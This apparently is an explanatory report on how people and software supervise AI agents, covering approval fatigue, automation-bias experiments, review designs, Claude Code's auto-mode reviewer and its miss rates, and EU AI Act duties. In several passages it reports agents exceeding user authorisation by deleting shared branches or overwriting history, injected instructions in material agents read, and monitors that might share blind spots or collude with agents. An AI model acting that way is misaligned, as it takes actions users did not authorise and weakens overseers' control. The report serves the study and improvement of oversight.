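Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a far higher share than for commands. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because plans come up less often and describe the work in terms users care about. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A user might reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas few people have strong views about how an agent lists the files in a folder. Neither rejection rate shows how many bad plans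 or commands users approved.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some system commands run without asking. Some 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users may have weighed the risk sensibly, but nobody was reviewing individual commands in those sessions, however attentive the user was.

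### How supervision changes with experience

Approving fewer actions doesn't always mean supervising less. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops or someone stops it.

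Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That would suit the refund run, where one well-timed halt is more useful than hundreds of hasty approvals. But The Decoder, an AI news site, concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran uninterrupted.

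Experienced users interrupt more often partly because of how they use approval requests. A newcomer who is asked about every step can redirect the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has turned the requests off has to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more correction. Not every interruption catches a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone.

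Agents also pause their own work. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for pausing, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the sessions, most of which involved software, where people can easily spot problems by running the code. A mistake such as sending a refund to the wrong customer is harder to spot because it doesn't produce an error message.

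### Checks that expose nothing

People who check the work can still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On another two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and on the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and let them read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked.

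In one task, the agent wrote code to total a club member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In most of the others they had done some checking.

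| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but not for anything in particular | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

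A common weakness was a vague check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. The finance manager could make a similar mistake by checking that the 20 trial refunds arrived but not whether they were owed.

Participants had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks they got right and about six on the others. Their ratings of their own thoroughness also indicated success, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. A retailer will therefore learn more about its reviewers by occasionally planting a fault and seeing who finds it than by asking them how sure they are.

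Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's concern about skill, because practice at delegating work didn't appear to help people judge it.

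After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, their checks were better targeted and they were better at recognising what they found, though they didn't check more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make people more alert, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This hints that a single success may be enough to restore misplaced trust, though only six people contributed to the second figure.

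The overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the charges task but only 8% in another. The tasks were also artificial, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the stakes felt low. Dissanayake and colleagues' result is more useful for showing where reviews fail than for predicting how often they will.

### When correcting the AI takes effort

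The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that effort affects automation bias. It reports that participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took more work. The experiment's results were less clear-cut than this summary suggests.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a suggested figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the workers could just mark a suggestion as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right number.

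Workers who had to enter a number made fewer corrections because of the extra effort, whether or not a correction was needed. They let more errors through, but they also changed fewer suggestions that were already right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time.

The retailer could see the same effect if rejecting a refund takes a written explanation but approving it takes one click. Whether that helps depends on which mistake is worse. Fewer wrong objections would spare customers annoying delays, but the change does more harm than good if reviewers then miss an error that sends $5,000 to the wrong account.

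The experiment gave little support to some of the proposed causes. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. Three examples were evidently not enough to build or destroy trust. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help either, though it was only 75 pence, and workers may already have been doing their best.

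Workers' general attitude to AI predicted their performance better. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes a week earlier, but for fewer than half of the workers. Because they didn't assign those attitudes, something else about the workers who favoured AI could explain the difference.

Workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of emissions reporting rules to recognise. Similarly, a finance manager who doesn't know how the shop records split shipments won't catch mistakes in those records by paying closer attention. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people's judgements better or worse.

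### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine has some of the most direct evidence about trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

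Doctors offered sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the effect on those cases alone could be about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, which means many doctors chose to look at advice that misled them.

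The trial compares good advice with bad advice but not with no advice, so some of the gap may come from the second group lacking help rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that partly addresses this problem. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

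Wrong AI suggestions can badly mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the right rating.

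| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, but little when it was right. A retailer that judged its reviewers by their everyday accuracy could easily miss this, because novices and experts perform about equally well when the suggestions are right. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions first, and it's unclear from the experiment how much those contributed to the errors.

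*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found a smaller effect. In 560 assessments with AI support, the pathologists changed their minds about whether a value was above or below a 25% threshold only 67 times. The AI's advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, but this is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. Under time pressure, the overall rate stayed at about 7%, but the resulting errors seemed to get larger.

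### Stakes, expertise and accountability

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some evidence that automation bias is weaker among experts doing tasks that suit their work. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found it to be much weaker.

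This is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 13.6%, because its testers had some expertise but no stake in the project. But the radiologists are a strong counterexample, because they were experts doing a familiar task and wrong suggestions still misled them. They had no real patient, so the experiment doesn't show whether real stakes would have protected them.

Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They couldn't reliably tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. That is encouraging, but the notes would also look similar if doctors had copied a chatbot that usually wrote what they would have written anyway.

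The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that change the size of the bias. This makes sense if diffused responsibility is one of the causes. A manager who has to explain a wrong refund to a customer has more reason to read the order than one whose approval is among six on a form. But Beck and colleagues' bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, so rewarding or penalizing reviewers for their accuracy may not be enough, especially when they don't know enough to spot the error.

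### When people ignore good advice

Relying too little on AI is also a mistake. If the agent correctly warns that an order is a split shipment and the manager pays the refund anyway, the retailer loses money, just as it does when the manager accepts a wrong recommendation. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the rejection of useful automated advice.

Kahn and colleagues tested for both mistakes. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

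In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9%. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups apparently ignored correct advice far more often, in 44–45% of cases.

That last figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved an AI, so about 524 easier rounds should have involved one. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. Some participants surely did ignore good advice, but the study doesn't show that people make this mistake ten times as often as the other.

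The finding that the cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but they were also better at the task in practice rounds and took part in 2025, three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible.

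A 2024 medical trial provides cleaner evidence that people can gain little from a model even when its advice could have helped them a great deal. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, which is no real difference. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

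These doctors and those in the Pakistan trial made opposite mistakes, with one group trusting a model too little and the other too much. Both mistakes are possible if people can't easily tell good advice from bad. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would then lead them to accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice. Beck and colleagues saw this trade-off in workers with a less favourable view of AI, who missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

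### What people and AI achieve together

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that combines results from experiments in 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer above about 70% of those working unaided.

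People working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, published in 2024 and mostly about older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, and the shortfall remains with generative AI.

This doesn't mean that removing the person would usually improve the result. In some experiments the human did better than the AI, and a manager often won't know beforehand which will do better. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments. In most of the tasks, the person and the AI produced an answer together, which is different from approving a payment. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

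Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test further, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the refund job, the pattern suggests having the agent match thousands of orders and a clerk who knows the shop's deliveries decide the doubtful ones. If the same clerk were instead asked to approve 380 finished refunds, they would mostly be repeating the agent's work with less information and less time than the agent had.

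## Improving approval decisions and delegating them to software

If a retailer's finance manager misses too many wrong refunds, the retailer can change how the manager reviews refunds or have software review them instead. The makers of coding agents have been moving toward review by software. Several ways of improving human review look promising, but few have good evidence behind them.

### Fewer requests, narrower rules

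Sending people fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, since someone who gets five a day can read them all, but the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, though the experiment did not test whether their attention would recover with fewer prompts.

When rules replace approval requests, some harmful actions go ahead without human review. How many depends on the rules, and the rules people write for themselves tend to be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version let it run any system command without asking. Another 43% let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same permission because such a program can delete files or send data anywhere. OpenAI advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to permit specific commands instead, such as the one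 that runs a project's tests. The retailer could likewise exempt refunds under $50 where the payment provider's records show two charges for one purchase. Exempting all refunds under $50 would let refunds for the split shipments through without review.

### Questions about the plan

Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of hundreds, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions help people spot a plan's faults. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained one planted error each. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, such as access to information that the task didn't supply. Another considered what would happen if a key step changed or failed.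 A third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts. It did significantly better than the "what if" group, but not significantly better than the people who got no questions.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group given questions about assumptions had less than half the odds of a correct judgement that the group without questions had. This seems to show that the questions did harm, but the analysis also exactly reverses the order of all four groups and which tasks were harder. That could happen if the analysis counted mistakes as successes, in which case the questions helped. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak support for adding questions to a plan review.

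The questions take up the reviewer's time and effort, and reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which ones are worth it. Participants rated the combination of both sets as the most helpful, but it didn't produce the best judgements.

### Evidence beside the request

A manager who sees the matched orders next to a proposed refund doesn't have to look them up. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how best to present such evidence, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps and screenshots.

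In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked its work with the ordinary display. One task was to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had mostly failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's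 process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price.

The researchers then built an improved checklist, linked it to the full record and tested it against the ordinary display on the same set of tasks. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. Judging from the published figures, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display.

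The checklist did save time. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with it and 271 without. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the checklist, at 4.8 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.6 without it.

This false confidence may arise because the evidence came from the agent itself. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's account, so it showed a green tick if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. A refund screen that gave the agent's reasons for calling an order a duplicate would have the same weakness. The delivery record would be more useful because it could show the manager that one order had arrived in two parcels.

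### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it. Designers can disrupt this with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes someone think before continuing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of such steps with AI advice.

In the experiment, 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table combines these last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

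| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps prevented some bad decisions, but people still did far worse on those meals than people who had no AI to mislead them, and overall performance hardly changed. Deciding first worked no better than waiting or clicking, so the experiment can't show that recording a judgement is what helps.

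Workers best resisted wrong suggestions with the designs they tended to dislike and distrust, so a company may find these steps hard to keep. On the harder measure, which required finding both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement, forcing steps significantly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work but not the others, although both groups improved at finding the ingredient to remove.

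In the later experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, which used longer, more realistic work, forcing questions showed no clear advantage over having none. Advice can also mislead people who decide first. Participants in the aircraft experiment answered before they saw the advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer.

The main drawback for the retailer is that the manager has to do the work before seeing the agent's answer. Doing this for all 380 refunds would defeat the purpose of the agent, but it is feasible for the 20 trial refunds. The manager could open each order, record whether it is a duplicate, and only then see what the agent decided.

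### Planting cases with known answers

The retailer can't learn how good its own reviewers are from any of these changes or from its log of approvals. A manager who refuses five refunds at random has the same approval rate as one who refuses the five that are wrong. To tell them apart, the retailer needs to know which refunds were wrong, and it can't learn that from complaints because few customers report a refund they weren't owed.

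To get the missing answer, the retailer can plant an invented split shipment in the queue, labelled as a duplicate, and record whether the manager refuses it. The harness has to recognise the case and pay nothing if the manager approves it. The retailer should also plant unusual but valid refunds, because otherwise a manager who refuses everything would get a perfect score. From both kinds of case, the retailer can estimate the catch rate and the rate of wrongly blocked actions, which it needs for the formula that determines when a gate is worthwhile.

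*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners are watching. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testing body knows.

The paper, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes something similar for companies that have agents do AI research. Monitoring software at these companies checks the agents' activity, and people then look at a tiny fraction of it. At Anthropic, for example, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. They would also plant flawed proposals among the decisions that a company reserves for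 humans and count how many the humans reject. They report that nobody has published a comparable test of the people behind the monitors. This gap is real, although Apollo has an interest in more testing because it tests such monitors for AI companies.

Small tests are imprecise. If a manager catches 15 of 20 planted refunds, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. With 75 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 65% to 83%. The test also covers only the faults someone thought to plant. As Pistillo and colleagues note, it probably overstates everyday performance too, since people who suspect a test behave differently. But planting one refund for every 20 real ones adds only 5% to the manager's reviewing time.

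### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 40% of the wrong refunds and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% get past both. The second review adds little if both miss the same refunds, for example because neither knows how the shop records split shipments. The second reviewer should therefore use different records if possible, and decide without seeing the first one's answer, because each may otherwise rely on the other.

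Two reviewers take twice the staff time, and if either can block a refund, together they will block more valid refunds than one would. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether two people supervise an agent better than one. In the nearest evidence, which concerns software reviewers, models that judged agents' work from transcripts did poorly, while a model that looked at images of the result recognised most false claims of success. A second reviewer may therefore add more by checking separate evidence than by rereading the agent's own account.

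### How Claude Code reviews its own commands

An automated reviewer could act as that second reviewer, but coding products now mostly use one to replace the first. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the default starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Each action the agent proposes goes through up to five steps.

1. **Written rules.** The harness first applies any rules that the user or company has set. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule sends it to the user.
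2. **Safe calls.** Searching and reading files normally needs no review, because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, since developers can usually undo them.
3. **Review.** A separate model judges most of what remains, including system commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.
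4. **Another route.** After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision.
5. **Return to the user.** After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

If nobody is there to answer, the harness ends the run instead.

Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's decisions, and an attacker can't reach the reviewer with instructions hidden in a web page. Including the explanations and tool results also made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

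For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code). The agent found branches on a shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The reviewer is meant to block the deletion because the user didn't clearly authorise it.

This design would not catch the retailer's fault. The reviewer would receive the manager's request to refund duplicate orders and the agent's proposed refund of order 4471, but not the order record, so it couldn't discover the split shipment. It can check whether the manager authorised a kind of action, but often not whether the agent has its facts right.

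Cursor, another coding product, gives its reviewer more information. According to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the reviewer can open files before deciding, because whether a command to run a program is safe may depend on what the program contains. However, the reviewer may then read text that an attacker has written. Codex's reviewer handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox, a restricted area in which the coding agent can work without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer as a separate agent whose approval replaces the user's.

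### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested an early version of its reviewer on three sets of actions: those from its employees' ordinary work, real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and invented attempts to leak data.

| Error | After the quick check | After the full review |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked an ordinary action (10,000 cases) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a real case of going too far (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
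| Missed an invented data leak (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to correct such mistakes with better instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

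Anthropic later had Apollo insert attacks into records of real coding work and used the results to improve the reviewer. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, with part of the improvement on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of how many it would miss in ordinary work.

Anthropic also commissioned a test in which outsiders hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% on average had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer could prevent few attacks. The reviewer in Codex made a larger difference in the same test, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

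### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Less severe harm was also more common in the flagged manual sessions.

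This is the best available evidence from real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users could choose their mode. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so if they follow that advice, the manual sessions will include more work that can do serious damage. The sample also includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

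The percentages also leave out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, confirmed harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Anthropic doesn't give the actual flagging rates. If they were similar, auto mode would keep its advantage.

Other companies have published less. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats with the reviewer turned on are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but this isn't directly comparable with the 7%, which is a share of chats. Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work, plus invented dangerous cases, but doesn't report a miss rate.

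OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees. As with a manager, a high approval rate doesn't show what the reviewer misses.

### Policy and exceptions

The argument for delegation is that people keep their authority by writing the policy and deciding the exceptions. Many organisations already work this way. For example, a finance manager who sets a spending limit doesn't approve every purchase below it.

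According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a company using Claude Code can require a person's approval for a specific action, and the reviewer can't approve it instead. The company can also ban an action, and neither the reviewer nor the user's request can override the ban. If the refund agent used similar software, the finance manager could require a person to approve the payment of the 380 refunds and let the reviewer handle everything else.

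Some settings are weaker than they look, however. Developers can override a company's "soft" blocks with a personal exception. If a user adds a block without including a short marker for the standard list, the new entry replaces that whole list, which could accidentally remove protection against dozens of other actions. A restriction that the user only types into the conversation can get lost, as Summer Yue's instruction apparently did.

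People might not write the policy themselves. Claude Code offers to draft a description of which systems it can trust, sometimes with rules, based on the user's project and recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit individual entries only afterwards. A user who approves a policy that a model wrote still exercises authority, but could approve it without reading it as easily as any other prompt.

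Exceptions have a different weakness. Unless a rule covers an action, a person decides on it only if the reviewer blocks it, so dangerous actions that the reviewer misses go ahead without a human decision. In the test on real cases, the reviewer missed about one in six dangerous actions.

People may also be slow to handle the exceptions they do receive. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. They also calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

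### A vendor's defaults

Critics can reply that whoever supplies the reviewer now makes most of the decisions. Changes to Claude Code's standard rules support this. According to Anthropic, earlier versions blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that others build on. A later version allowed routine changes, and the current one allows changes to any branch except those whose names suggest they publish software. It still checks the changes for dangers such as leaked passwords. A company that relied on the old rule had to notice that it had changed and write its own rule to keep the restriction.

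Updates can also make the rules stricter. Later versions block many more kinds of action, including removing security tests and asking cloud services for a machine's credentials. The vendor also overrides the user's own policy to protect the user. Auto mode ignores a user's permission to run any Python program, because that permission would let dangerous commands skip the review.

Users can return to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone, so they keep the authority to overrule the vendor on anything they have thought about. The vendor's rules and model decide everything else. A policy-writer is also least likely to have foreseen those cases, so the claim that people keep control by setting policy is only partly right.

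### Whether agent and reviewer share errors

A reviewer from the same company as the agent might make the same mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee or even collude with them. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent has less opportunity to persuade it. But if both interpret "clean up" as permission to overwrite something, hiding the reasoning won't prevent the mistake. The misses that Anthropic examined suggest that this happens. In those cases, the agent exceeded its permission and the reviewer wrongly concluded that the user had agreed.

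That still doesn't show that shared origins caused the mistakes. The phrase may be ambiguous, and people can misjudge it too. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people also did worse on the commands the software missed. A fair test would have software reviewers from different companies judge the same actions and count how often each misses what the others catch. None of the three vendors has published such a test of its reviewer.

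The retailer would probably benefit more from giving the reviewer separate information than from choosing a different brand of model for it. A reviewer that can read the delivery records could catch a split shipment even if it runs on the same model as the agent.

### Losing practice

The last objection is that people who stop reviewing routine actions will be unprepared for the difficult ones. Bainbridge made this point about industrial operators in 1983. With automated review, the problem is worse when the software pauses partway through a job the user hasn't been following, because the user must then decide on an action without knowing what led up to it.

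Nobody appears to have tracked whether users of automated reviewers get worse at making approval decisions themselves. The limited evidence suggests that people lose little skill by giving up routine approvals. In the experiment with silent defects in code, programming skill predicted who fixed them, but experience with agents did not. People learn to recognise a bad command or a wrong refund by doing the work, and they learn little about it from clicking "approve" hundreds of times. A clerk who stops processing refunds is more likely to lose that knowledge than a manager who stops approving each one.

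Feedback seems to improve decisions more than volume does. In the same experiment, people fixed more of the defects after seeing how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may have helped too. A retailer that delegates routine approvals could therefore have the manager judge a few planted refunds each week, using the order records but without seeing the agent's answer, and then tell the manager which ones were wrong.

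## What the law requires and who is responsible

The retailer can mostly decide how closely to supervise its refund agent, but the law limits that choice for some other systems. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decided which of the retailer's customers could pay in instalments would be, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

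### Which systems the AI Act covers

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a closed list. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

The instalment agent would stay on the high-risk list even if a person approved every credit decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on what a system is for, which human involvement doesn't change. Splitting the work between one agent that collects payment records and another that scores them wouldn't change the classification either, because the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system.

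Human involvement can matter indirectly, because a provider can claim an exemption for a system that, for example, only does preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished. But systems that profile people, as a credit agent does, don't qualify.

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the retailer buys a finished credit product, it is a deployer. An organisation can take on a provider's duties by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, according to Data Protection Report's legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). A retailer that builds its credit agent on a general-purpose model could therefore have both sets of duties.

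### Article 14, clause by clause

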